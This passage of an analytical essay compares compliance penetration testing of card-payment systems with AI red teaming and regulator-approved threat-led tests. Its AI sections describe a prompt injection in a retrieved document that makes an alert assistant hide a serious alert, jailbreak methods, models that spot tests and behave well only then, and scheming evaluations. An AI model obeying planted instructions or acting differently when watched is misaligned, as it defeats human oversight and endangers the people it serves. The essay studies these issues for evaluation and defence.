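This wide-scope penetration test found weaknesses in weeks that an assessment Target passed had not revealed. If the tills were as exposed in September as they were in December, Target had no effective segmentation, and its whole network should have been in scope, including the meat scales. But Krebs' account doesn't cover any penetration test from before the breach. Perhaps an earlier tester found the same weaknesses and Target ignored them, or the tester only looked at a small part of the network.

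Verizon also tested Target from the outside, between 3 and 14 February 2014. This time its testers found some weaknesses but could not get into any systems. Target had been making rapid repairs by then, which may partly explain the difference. Still, a company that had bought only the external test would have received a reassuring report, even though the real intruders had come in with a contractor's login.

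### Compliant until breached

Companies like Heartland often turn out not to have been compliant. Visa's head of data security, Eduardo Perez, told American Banker in 2009 that every company that had suffered a card data breach so far had been materially out of compliance at the time. Visa and Mastercard temporarily took Heartland off their lists of compliant providers. According to Kaplan, they said something had changed in the two weeks after the assessment. Carr complained that the standard's wording made any company that suffered a breach non-compliant by definition. Perez disagreed, saying that a compliant company could technically be breached.

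The card brands' explanation doesn't account for a flaw that had existed for years. Either the standard covered the faulty web form and assessors had repeatedly missed a violation, or the standard was too narrow and a fully compliant company could have had the same flaw. Something else may well have changed in those two weeks, but the intruders had got in four months earlier.

Bob Russo, the general manager of the PCI Security Standards Council, told Kaplan that no breach investigation had ever pointed to negligence by an assessor. Combined with Perez's claim, this meant that the fault always lay with the breached company, even when it had recently passed, and never with the standard or the assessors.

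These claims are hard to refute partly because the standard is so long. Suppose a well-run firm has to meet 300 requirements, as Target did, and meets each of them on 99.5 per cent of days. If the lapses are independent, it meets all 300 on only 22 per cent of days (0.995 to the power of 300). An investigator of a breach on any of the other days could truthfully report that the firm was non-compliant, even if the lapse had nothing to do with the breach.

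The real figures may not be very different. Verizon's *2020 payment security report infographic* (2020) says that only 27.9 per cent of organisations maintained full compliance with PCI DSS, and that the rate had fallen since 2016, the best year measured. *The State of PCI DSS Compliance* (2022) explains that Verizon has published global analyses of PCI DSS assessments since 2010. The figure is old and predates the current version of the standard, but it gives a rough idea of how common lapses were.

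It also provides a baseline for Perez's claim. If 72 per cent of all firms are out of compliance and compliance makes no difference to security, then about 72 per cent of breached firms will be out of compliance too. Perez reported 100 per cent. The higher figure would suggest that the standard helps if investigators had searched equally hard at firms that had not been breached, but a forensic team that knows there was a break-in has every reason to keep looking until it finds the cause. The two figures are also more than a decade apart.

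A fair test of the standard would use compliance verdicts recorded before any breach. Assessors' verdicts meet that condition, and Heartland and Target had both passed. If a verdict can be thrown out after a breach, it wasn't worth much beforehand, when acquirers and merchants were relying on it. Kaplan quotes Mogull, who similarly thought the Council should either stop passing such companies or admit that its standard was imperfect.

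### What the victims can't prove

Critics can misread the same cases in the opposite direction. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, of which 900 pass their assessments and 100 don't. Over the next year 24 of them suffer a breach:

| | Firms | Breaches | Risk of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Did not pass | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| All firms | 1,000 | 24 | 2.4% |

Firms that passed had a third of the risk of firms that didn't. Even so, 18 of the 24 victims, or three quarters, had passed, because most firms had. Looking only at the victims would therefore make the test seem less useful than it was.

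Heartland and Target both belong among the 18. They show that a company can pass and still suffer a severe breach, so the certificate is not a guarantee. But these two cases don't establish whether passing goes with a higher or lower risk, because that depends on the other numbers in the table.

Even the full table would not show that the assessment prevented any breaches. The 900 firms might have better managers and bigger budgets, and might have had the same 18 breaches without the assessment. The certificate would then still be useful to a merchant choosing a payment processor, because the firms that hold it would be safer. But a regulator who forced the other 100 firms through the same process might not make them any safer.

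There were also only 24 breaches, few enough for chance to matter. Given the standard margin of error, the risk for firms that passed could be anywhere from about a seventh to about four fifths of the risk for the rest.

### A shop with 35 flaws

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, avoided some of these problems by building a working online shop, BuggyCart, and planting 35 security flaws in it. A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of these, and the Council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those 29 to pass.

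The researchers then ordered scans from six commercial services, four of which the Council had approved. After each scan, they fixed only what the service required and ordered another scan. When the service certified the shop, they counted the detectable flaws that remained.

| Service | Price | Approved by the Council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
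| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified a shop that should have failed. None found its two SQL injection flaws, although SQL injection had let intruders into Heartland more than a decade earlier. Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 4 used the same scanning system as Scanner 1 and gave the same results for about a sixth of the price, while the cheapest approved service left fewer flaws in place than either. This is roughly what we would expect from the lemons argument.

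Some of the failures were technical. SQL injection is hard to detect from outside, and the traffic records suggest that the scanners tried to find it. Other failures look more like leniency. All six services noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the Council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only two demanded a fix. Rahaman and colleagues pointed out that a strict vendor may lose customers who get tired of failing. They still thought reform was practical, because a single body approves the vendors and can remove them. The Council told them that it removed or warned some vendors after customers complained, and that it kept changing its own test sites to stop scanners from gaming them.

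The researchers also checked 1,203 real websites that took card payments, using a tool that ran only 17 of the tests to avoid disrupting business. Of these sites, 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. This figure is less solid than the results from the planted flaws, because the researchers had no certificates showing that the sites had passed a scan. They assumed that most had, since banks demand one. The most common disqualifying flaw, found on 63 per cent of sites, was a missing check on scripts loaded from elsewhere, which would have taken an attacker some work to exploit. Only 5 per cent of the sites had a database open to the internet, and 14 per cent let sensitive information travel unencrypted.

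By contrast, *Cardpliance* (Mahmud, Acharya and colleagues, 2020) examined popular Android apps and found a "largely positive picture" of their compliance with PCI DSS.

The BuggyCart experiment covers automated scans, not penetration tests or on-site assessments. Most merchants never have an on-site assessment, because the card brands generally require one only from companies with more than a million transactions a year. Smaller merchants rely on scans and a questionnaire they fill in themselves. Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could check only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest merchant questionnaire, so the bank largely has to trust the merchant's answers to the rest.

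### Perfect compliance with an imperfect text

A company could also meet every requirement honestly and still be insecure if the requirements had gaps. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for such gaps in three American standards, which cover federal tax data, card payments and the electricity grid. At least three researchers read each standard line by line, assumed that an organisation did exactly what the standard required and nothing more, and noted what could still go wrong.

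They found 148 concerns, 46 of them in version 3.2 of PCI DSS, which had 851 separate controls. They rated eight of the 46 as high risk. To check their judgement, they showed 20 of the 46 to an expert from an organisation that belonged to the Council. He had seen 18 of them in practice and thought the other two were plausible. Only one person checked the concerns, but his job was to work with the standard, so he had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

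One of the eight high-risk concerns was that version 3.2 required companies to correct the weaknesses a penetration tester found, but didn't say how soon or who was responsible. An assessor said that companies often put off the repairs, then assigned one or two people to work on them full-time in the last 30 to 40 days before an inspection. A company that did this could know about an exploitable weakness for most of a year and still pass. The current Requirement 11.4.4 still gives companies a lot of control over when they make repairs.

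Stevens and colleagues also objected that a company could pass with no security at all outside its cardholder data environment, which would give an attacker an easy place to start. They called this a moderate risk because the attacker would still need several more weaknesses to reach the card data. The group drafting version 4 told them it had already changed the section on segmentation, but clients can still leave isolated machines out of scope.

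An expert on the electricity standard said that the regulator fined companies even for violations they had found and reported themselves, so a company that looked harder than the rules required risked being worse off. Online retailers gave the blog Assume Breach much the same reason for keeping their penetration tests narrow.

The study shows that full compliance can leave known kinds of security holes open. But the researchers estimated risks from the written rules and did not count breaches at companies that followed them.

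### Hospitals

Kwon and Johnson (2013), two researchers at Dartmouth College, came closer to measuring the effect of compliance on breaches. Their paper, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 243 American hospitals. Hospitals have to obey health-data laws such as HIPAA, which protects patients' records. The paper compared the breaches each hospital had suffered with how compliant the hospital believed it was.

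A simple comparison could mislead, because poor compliance may lead to a breach, but a breach may also reduce compliance. Kwon and Johnson therefore used simultaneous equations, a statistical method that estimates both effects at once. In hospitals with mature security operations, they found that breaches reduced compliance, while compliance had no effect on actual security.

Perhaps a hospital with a mature security team already does most of what the law demands, so the extra paperwork doesn't protect anyone. The law could still help hospitals that had neglected security. The result also depends on hospitals judging their own compliance. So does an earlier survey of 204 hospitals, *Security Practices and Regulatory Compliance in the Healthcare Industry* (Kwon and Johnson, 2012), which examined which combinations of 17 security practices went with perceived compliance. Neither study isolates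 the effect of a penetration test.

*Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) looks at why so many companies fail to comply with the card standard. It compares the standard with HIPAA and two European laws, the GDPR on personal data and NIS2 on the security of important services, to see whether stronger enforcement goes with higher compliance. It measures success mainly by how many organisations implement the rules. That helps a regulator decide how to enforce a rule, but even a rule that everyone follows may do little to prevent breaches.

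### The missing comparison

None of the studies cited here compares breaches at companies that had a penetration test with breaches at similar companies that had none. They also don't compare thorough tests with shallow ones, which is the difference the argument about compliance tests is about. The evidence shows that nobody should treat a pass as proof of security, particularly a pass on an automated scan, but it doesn't show how many breaches, if any, required penetration tests have prevented.

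A proper comparison would need many companies. Suppose a good test cuts the risk of a breach from 3 per cent a year to 2 per cent, which would be a large benefit. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would have to follow about 3,800 tested firms and 3,800 untested ones for a year. Untested firms would be hard to find, because the standard requires tests of every firm it fully applies to. Firms that ignore the rule probably neglect other things too, which would bias the comparison.

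Comparing thorough tests with shallow ones would avoid that problem, but researchers would need to know what each test covered, and clients usually keep their test reports private. Some companies also never discover their breaches, or never admit to them. A thorough tester might make a client look worse in the data by finding an intruder that a shallow tester would have missed.

The thresholds in the card brands' rules might help researchers avoid some of these problems. The brands require on-site assessments only above a certain number of transactions, so a researcher could compare breach rates at companies just above and just below the threshold, which should be alike in most other ways. However, this would measure the value of the on-site assessment, not of the penetration test.

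Repeating the BuggyCart experiment with penetration testers instead of scanners would be easier. Researchers could hire a dozen firms at different prices to test identical copies of the same flawed network, and count the flaws each one found. This would show how much a typical compliance test misses and whether a more expensive one misses less, but researchers would still have to find out whether clients fix the flaws that testers report.

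## Do the same complaints apply to AI red teaming?

The charge that AI red teaming is partly for show goes back to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer, Sinha and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They argued that presenting red teaming as the answer to every AI risk came close to security theatre, a display of protection that does little to protect anyone, though they did not call the testing worthless. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, had mentioned red teaming eight times without specifying which flaws testers should look for, who should take part, or what should happen to the findings.

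Feffer and colleagues examined public reports of six exercises. Five tested particular models or products: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also classified 104 research papers and read the comments that companies, academics and others sent to NIST, the US standards agency.

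All six exercises found harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic methods had apparently missed. None led to a decision not to release the model. Only three produced published examples of the behaviour, none had a full account of its cost, and readers often could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues warned that without such details, red teaming could be reduced to an "approval-stamping process".

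Six exercises are a small sample, and the researchers could see only what developers had chosen to publish. A developer that shelved a model because of its testers' findings might never have published a report, so we can't conclude much from all six models going ahead. It is more worrying that the reports don't mention repairs, when PCI DSS at least requires a retest.

### The model without its surroundings

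Testers often examine a model on its own, although most people use it inside a larger product. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that summarises security alerts for a company's staff and recommends how urgent each one is. An attacker plants an instruction in a document that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant follows the instruction and marks a serious alert as minor, so no human looks at it. A tester who only typed forbidden questions into the underlying model would miss this weakness. So would one who only attacked the servers, because the attacker didn't need to steal a password or break into a server.

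CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, reported in *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) that most exercises cover a single model in isolation. Its account draws on a workshop it held in December 2024 with people from companies, universities and government. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta make the same complaint in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). They want red teams to be involved in seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to its retirement, and to start by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

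*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) makes the most systematic comparison, examining which stages of a red-team engagement appeared in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the tester and the client agree on goals, scope and rules. None reported scanning for weaknesses, analysing them, or exploiting ordinary software either. All 99 reported an attack on an AI component, which none of the 69 cyber papers did.

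These figures show what people write papers about, which may differ from what they do. An academic who attacks a public chatbot has no client to hold a scoping call with, and a developer may plan its private exercises carefully without publishing the plan. Still, neither group of testers seems to cover systems like the alert assistant.

The motive for the narrow scope also looks different in AI red teaming. Some online retailers cut the scope of their penetration tests because they were afraid of what a tester would find, but no AI developer in this literature admits to a similar motive. CSET attributes the narrow scope to testers' limited time. A developer also can't test every product that other companies will build on its model. OpenAI wrote in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations had treated models like chatbots, which suggests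 it now considers this approach dated.

### Six months, then days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test new models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the newer o3 had days. The sources thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

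The older figure is consistent with Feffer and colleagues' findings, since two of their six cases involved six or seven months of red teaming before release. But even then, members of the public and paid crowdworkers spent only about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested.

OpenAI's own account is more reassuring. In its answers to a company survey, which the campaign group Future of Life Institute published as *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it wrote that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch. Both accounts could be true, since an assessor might have spent weeks on an early version and days on the final one. The early work would be less useful the more the model had changed in later training, just as a test of the retailer's old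 directory server would reveal little about its replacement.

The number of days is a crude measure in any case, because software can send a model thousands of prompts in an hour. Human ingenuity is harder to speed up, and after the launch the public can apply far more of it than the testers could. Twenty testers working five eight-hour days put in 800 hours. If a million users each try for one minute to get round the safeguards, they put in nearly 17,000 hours.

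All this evidence of shrinking testing windows concerns one company at one time, and the people who complained were anonymous. But their complaint closely matches McGraw's about last-minute tests of ordinary software.

### Who picks the testers and who publishes

In the same survey, OpenAI listed outside assessors including the US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes and the specialist testers METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI reports their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents a developer publishes about a model and its tests. It used the same phrase in its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The developer therefore decides which findings are possible and relevant to report.

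In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI argues that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation". According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI reviews the assessors' drafts only to prevent the release of proprietary or risky information. It pays them in money or computing power, and payment never depends on a favourable result.

That last promise deals with a problem hardly anyone had raised. The retailer's penetration tester doesn't get a bonus for a clean report either. The pressure comes from wanting to be hired again, and it may be worse in AI, because only the developer can give a tester access to an unreleased model. Even a government institute, which doesn't need the fee, needs that access. A penetration tester who annoys one client can look for work with thousands of others, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced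 models.

Feffer and colleagues wrote that a developer's own team may never recommend blocking a release because it has a conflict of interest, while an outside team that might recommend it usually has no power to block it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal processes but can't replace them. It describes the supply of outside assessors as "relatively nascent".

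None of this shows that any particular tester has softened a finding. The suspicion is based on who controls access and publication, much as the complaint about penetration testers is based mainly on who pays them.

### Old prompts in new tools

Haroon Meer complained that penetration testers had come to imitate one another. Imitation is even easier in AI red teaming, because an attack on a language model is often just a piece of text that anyone can copy into a file and run against the next model.

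CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*, a survey of 23 tools, suggests that a lot of testing works like this. Eighteen of the tools could run tests directly, and most of those sent ready-made prompts through a fixed process. A tool with fixed prompts can't adjust its next question to the model's last answer. It also can't include a new attack until a developer adds it, and many of the tools had no active developer. More than half used another AI model to judge the answers, and the survey found nothing in their documentation about how reliable those judgements were.

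Researchers, by contrast, tend to study elaborate attacks. The 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues collected include attacks that disguise a request in a cipher or a rarely used language, hide it in an image, or automatically alter a prompt until it works. Majumdar and colleagues point out that real attackers are often less sophisticated. Sinha and colleagues repeat a related criticism of research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules): researchers often fail to ask whether an attacker could have found the same material with a web search. For example, they often test whether a model will explain how to build a bomb, although related information is on Wikipedia. Such a test can reveal a brittle safeguard, but researchers learn little from it about how much danger the answer adds.

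Running old attacks is still worthwhile because many of them still work. Feffer and colleagues found that developers' public responses to the papers had been muted and most of the flaws had persisted. Testing with a file of known prompts is a reasonable minimum, like running a vulnerability scan on a network. The PCI Security Standards Council had to state explicitly that a scan is not a penetration test, but no body has the authority to make the same distinction for AI red teaming.

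### Reading the result as a guarantee

A promise to red-team a model for safety is only a promise to measure something, but CSET warned that people often hear it as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. Geer and Harthorne's caution about failed break-ins also applies to AI red teaming. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say a tester who finds nothing should report only that the tested scenarios did not succeed under the stated assumptions.

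If testers try one attack on the alert assistant 300 times and it never works, they can be about 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below 1 per cent. An attacker who can make 10,000 attempts might still succeed almost 100 times. The figure applies only to that attack, and a differently worded instruction might work every time.

A list of successful attacks can also mislead readers if they assume the developer has dealt with them. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "performative" unless the organisation tracks the findings, ranks them by risk, acts on them and checks that the fixes haven't caused new problems. Under PCI DSS, companies must at least make repairs before their next inspection, but AI developers often face no inspection.

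### Testing without a mandate

Much AI red teaming began as voluntary discovery, which seriously weakens the parallel with compliance tests. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack an early version of Claude although no standard required it, and some people attack language models just for fun. A developer can use successful attacks to train a safer model, so it has a reason to want its testers to succeed. In the market for lemons, the trouble came from clients who wanted a certificate and cared little about the findings.

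Testers and developers have also published unwelcome results. Feffer and colleagues note that one exercise produced a public set of 38,961 attacks for others to use. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model included Apollo Research's tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. Once a model is on the market, outsiders can publish findings about it without being anyone's contractor, a freedom penetration testers rarely have. One group of researchers found a way to make ChatGPT output parts of its training data, told OpenAI, and published 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack harder only after publication, and also banned it in its terms of use.

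In a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98 per cent of respondents agreed that companies building highly capable AI should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. Agreeing in a survey is easy, but the retailers who wanted "credibility but not competence" would probably not have agreed.

However, a developer who tests voluntarily can also choose to test less when a competitor is about to launch, as the Financial Times' sources described. PCI DSS, by contrast, sets a minimum that even a client who cares nothing about security has to meet. If laws and customers start to require red teaming, developers who want only the certificate will have a reason to buy it. The complaints about compliance tests are therefore partly a forecast for AI red teaming. The evidence that they already apply is strongest for the complaints about scope and about how people read the results.

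### A branch of cyber red teaming?

Sinha and colleagues think AI red teaming should stop being a separate field, and call it a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. Their main argument is that attackers look for the weakest link in a system, whether that is the model, the software around it, or the way the two interact. Parts that are secure on their own can be insecure together, and good controls can secure a system even if its parts are insecure. A red team that tests only the model or only the software therefore doesn't act like a real attacker.

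They also argue that security testers already have most of what AI red teaming lacks, including written rules of engagement, ways to work out who is likely to attack, procedures for reporting flaws, and well-maintained tools. Cyber red teaming expanded to cover the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices in turn. Adding AI would be quicker and cheaper than building a second set of institutions.

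Opponents of this view think AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software. Some want separate centres for reporting AI flaws, and separate reward schemes with their own rules for people who find them. They fear that security practices would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if AI systems are fundamentally different, their vulnerabilities are of the same kind as those in ordinary software.

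CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) gives the opponents some support. After attending DEF CON that year, its researchers concluded that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for attacking a language model with prompts. They considered this and hacking the software around the model "two distinct types of testing" that need different expertise and can't replace each other. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* raises a more political objection, according to Digital Government Hub's summary. It calls for the public to help decide what counts as harm and for red teaming to address inequalities of power. Network specialists have no particular qualifications for either task.

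Majumdar and colleagues take a middle position. They urge AI red teams to learn from decades of security testing, but admit in their conclusion that those lessons may not apply, because AI systems behave probabilistically and are closely tied to society.

CSET's point is compatible with a merger, since a single team can employ both kinds of specialist. Sinha and colleagues advise security teams to bring in psychologists, chemists or virologists when the risks call for them. Their case is strong for something like the alert assistant, which has access to a company's data and tools. It is weaker for a chatbot that encourages a distressed user to harm himself, because no intruder is involved and it is hard to decide what the chatbot should have done. Security specialists can probably supply the test procedure in both cases, but they can define failure only for the alert assistant.

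### How a model differs from a network

Nobody could dispute that something had gone wrong when the retailer's tester logged in to a payment server through an old backup account, but failures of AI models are often more debatable. Feffer and colleagues found that 69 of the 104 papers they reviewed dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people disagree about, such as hate speech. Just 19 dealt only with risks that practically everyone would condemn, such as leaking private data. Strict safeguards can also block harmless requests, and one set led a model to refuse to explain how to buy a can of coke. Lacking a standard, the organisers of a 2024 DEF CON contest counted as a flaw anything that significantly contradicted the model's documentation.

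Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose a more general test. An attacker has penetrated an AI system if he can, with realistic access, make it violate one of its objectives. The objectives should be specific and settled before the test. One might be that the alert assistant must never downgrade a serious incident without a human analyst's approval. A wrong answer that no attacker induced is a fault in the model, but it isn't a penetration. The test works well for a system with one job, but a general chatbot has no single purpose. Its developer would probably write the list of objectives, just as the retailer writes its own list of critical systems.

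Outputs also vary between runs. Suppose a planted instruction fools the alert assistant in 2 per cent of tries. A tester who tries it once will almost certainly miss the weakness. Ten tries give an 18 per cent chance of seeing it, and a 95 per cent chance takes 149 tries. Repairs are also harder to confirm. The retailer had only to delete the backup account and check that it was gone, but here the attack would have a 13 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row even if the company's change did nothing.

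Some weaknesses have no known patch. Researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny changes to a picture can make a model misidentify it, and Sinha and colleagues report little progress in preventing this. Ordinary computing has a few such problems, including Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the protocol that directs internet traffic, which relies on networks trusting one another. Security teams manage these problems by blocking particular exploits, making attacks harder, and adding other layers of defence. The alert assistant's owner could similarly leave the model as it is and require a person to approve every downgrade. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download has fewer options, because it can't repair the copies people have downloaded.

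The harm from a failure often falls on outsiders. The Heartland breach also harmed outsiders, whose card details were stolen, but the card brands had a stake in the losses and could impose rules on everyone who handled cards. Someone whose employer is attacked with the help of an AI model may have no contract with the model's developer and no say in the developer's testing. Testing can also put outsiders at risk. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a misconfigured outside evaluation had let its models reach the public internet.

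Finally, a model may recognise a test. The retailer's firewall applies the same rules to a tester as to an attacker, but a language model may find clues in the test's text, such as an invented company or a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave. A model that behaved well only when it noticed such clues would pass the test but misbehave in use. The PCI Security Standards Council had a milder version of this problem with scanners that gamed its test sites. Repeating an AI test 300 times wouldn't help, because the same clues would be there each time.

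## Can rules on scope and timing stop a test from being too narrow?

The PCI Security Standards Council has tightened its rules on scope since 2008. A client now has to show why a machine can be left out of a test, but it still draws up the list of machines to be tested. In Britain and the European Union, the largest banks and some other financial firms must get a regulator to approve the scope before the attack begins.

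### From the payment machines to whatever can reach them

In 2008 a client could narrow a test quite easily. The PCI Security Standards Council's supplement *Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing* (2008) set the scope as the cardholder data environment and every system and network connected to it. But if the client had segmented its network and the assessor had verified the segmentation, the tester could ignore everything outside the environment, and nobody had to attack the firewall first. The invented retailer could probably have bought a test of only its 40 payment machines. A strict assessor might have objected that the directory server was connected to those machines, but the supplement didn't mention directory servers.

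By 2015 the PCI Security Standards Council had adopted today's stricter rule, under which a machine is out of scope only if an attacker who took it over could not endanger the card data. Testers also had to attack the segmentation. From each network that the client believes to be isolated, the tester looks for machines and open connections on the other side. If anything in the cardholder data environment responds, the client must either close the route or pay for a full penetration test of that route. On a very large network, the tester may test only a sample of the isolated segments, as long as the sample covers every kind of control in use.

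This check alone would not have caught the retailer's weakness, because the firewall was working correctly. The dangerous route ran through the directory server, which the tester attacked only because it was on the list of targets.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) advises clients to assume that everything is in scope until someone has verified otherwise. One of its worked examples is almost identical to the retailer's network. In that example, the shared directory server is in scope, and the office computers can stay out only after a test has confirmed that nobody can use the server as a bridge.

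The Council suggests several controls for such a network. Accounts that staff use from the office should have no access to the payment machines. Administrators should be able to manage the directory server only from its own part of the network, and should need a second proof of identity besides a password to reach the payment machines from there. Requiring that second proof would have stopped the retailer's tester, who had only a guessed password. The Council admits that its examples don't cover an attacker who takes over an administrator's account in the office network and reuses it elsewhere. For that case, it recommends limiting each administrator's account to the machines that person looks after.

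The Council also warned that attackers often start with a system the client has declared out of scope and work their way towards the card data, much as the Heartland intruders had moved in from the corporate network.

Testers now get more information too. In 2008 the client and tester first decided whether the tester should know anything in advance. The 2015 guidance recommends giving the tester documents whenever possible, including a list of the services that should be visible from outside the environment and an explanation of how authorised users get in. With these, a tester can spot a service that shouldn't be there. The PCI Security Standards Council also suggests that testers read earlier test reports and recent scan results, and check whether the client fixed last year's findings. If last year's tester had reported the old backup account, this year's tester could try it right away.

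In September 2017 the PCI Security Standards Council reorganised the scope section of its testing guidance, mainly to make it clearer. Version 4.0 of the standard, published in 2022, added tests from inside the cardholder data environment and the list of changes that a client must evaluate. Version 4.0.1 kept both. Much of the detail is still only in the supplements, which are advice and can't override the standard.

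### What the client still decides

The weakest point is the list of critical systems outside the cardholder data environment, which the client writes. When the 2015 guidance came out, the security consultancy NII Consulting noticed that it let the client decide whether to include some systems. Under the guidance, a test "may include" systems unrelated to card data, to make sure that they couldn't endanger it. NII pointed out that this could bring the client's entire network into the test. But a client in a hurry can just as easily read it as permission to leave all the unrelated systems out.

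Honest clients also leave relevant systems out of scope by mistake. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, a set of slides from the security firm Novacoast, Sosa, Ziegler and Johnson give the example of Active Directory Certificate Services, a Windows component that issues digital certificates, which other machines accept as proof of identity. An attacker who can get it to issue the wrong certificate may be able to log in as an administrator. They say it is "rarely in scope", although exploiting it affects the cardholder data environment. Novacoast sells tests, so it has a reason to mention what other testers overlook, but the mistake is plausible. If the retailer ran this component on one of the 1,959 machines it left off its list, the list should have had 42 machines instead of 41.

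Social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) is optional. The PCI Security Standards Council only suggests that a client that leaves it out might write down why, particularly if someone has attacked its staff this way in the past 12 months. So a company that lost passwords to a fraudulent email in March could leave such emails out of its June test and record its reasons.

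The client may also offer the tester a copy of its systems instead of the live ones, to avoid disrupting business. The tester must then confirm that the copy has the same controls, and the client must make any repairs on the live systems. Testing a copy works well for flaws like a badly written web form, which will be equally bad in both places, but less well for things left behind on the live systems. For example, a copy of the retailer's network built from the official design would probably not contain a backup account that everyone had forgotten.

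### When an authority has to approve the scope

Threat-led tests take the final decision on scope away from the client. The Bank of England has run such a programme, CBEST, with Britain's other financial regulators for more than a decade. The European Central Bank publishes a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which national authorities adapt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since required some firms to run these tests. Article 26 covers the tests and Article 27 covers the testers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), a technical standard that follows TIBER-EU closely, sets out the details.

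Few organisations have to go through this kind of test. DORA's list is mainly systemically important banks, payment firms that handle more than €150 billion a year, the largest trading venues and insurers, and the institutions that settle securities trades. Authorities can exempt a firm on the list if its risks don't justify a test, or add other financial firms. The invented retailer would not qualify, so suppose for now that it is a large bank with the same network.

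The bank's test begins with a letter from the authority. Within six months the bank must submit a scope document that lists all its critical or important functions, such as taking card payments, and explains why each is included or left out. For each included function, the bank must also name the computer systems that support it and propose "flags", which are goals for the testers, such as altering a payment record. The bank's management body approves the document first. The authority then approves it only if it is complete and would lead to an appropriate and effective test.

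Usually, as under PCI DSS, somebody has to notice that a system such as the directory server has been left off the list. DORA instead requires the bank to name the systems behind card payments, and an official who has seen other banks' lists can ask where the logins are handled. *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the Bank of England's guide for participants, also puts scoping before procurement, so a firm bidding for the work can't win it by offering to test less.

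Next, an outside firm spends about four weeks gathering intelligence on who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it, including leaked passwords, careless posts by employees and anything for sale on criminal marketplaces. The firm then proposes scenarios, and the bank picks at least three, of which no more than one can be based on an imagined future threat. The authority must approve the intelligence report too.

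The attack on the live systems lasts at least 12 weeks, a minimum the European Commission based on experience with TIBER-EU. The staff who defend the network don't know about the test, because defenders who expect one are more alert than usual. (In 2008 the PCI Security Standards Council recommended nearly the opposite, which was to tell everyone affected and test during a maintenance window.) A small control team inside the bank manages the test, and the testers report to it and to the authority at least once a week.

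If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so they can try the next stage. Leg-ups serve much the same purpose as the cards Haroon Meer proposed in 2011.

The closure phase can take longer than the attack. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The defenders must write their own within ten weeks of the end of the attack, and by then both sides must also have replayed what they did, step by step. Once the authority has accepted these reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For each finding, the plan must give the root cause, the staff responsible for the repair and the expected completion date. Stevens and colleagues had complained that PCI DSS specified neither a deadline nor a responsible person. The bank still proposes its own dates, but must submit them to its regulator. At the end, the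 authority signs an attestation.

At full length, these stages take about 60 weeks, or 14 months, not counting the time the authority spends reading. BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, one company's notes on the rules, gives a typical duration of 9 to 14 months and a typical budget of €150,000 to €500,000. It doesn't give a source for the budget, and the company doesn't have to commission such tests, so the figure is only a rough guide. An outside team must include at least three testers. If three testers worked full-time for 12 weeks, they would put in 1,440 hours, 18 times as many as the retailer bought.

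### What 13 tests found

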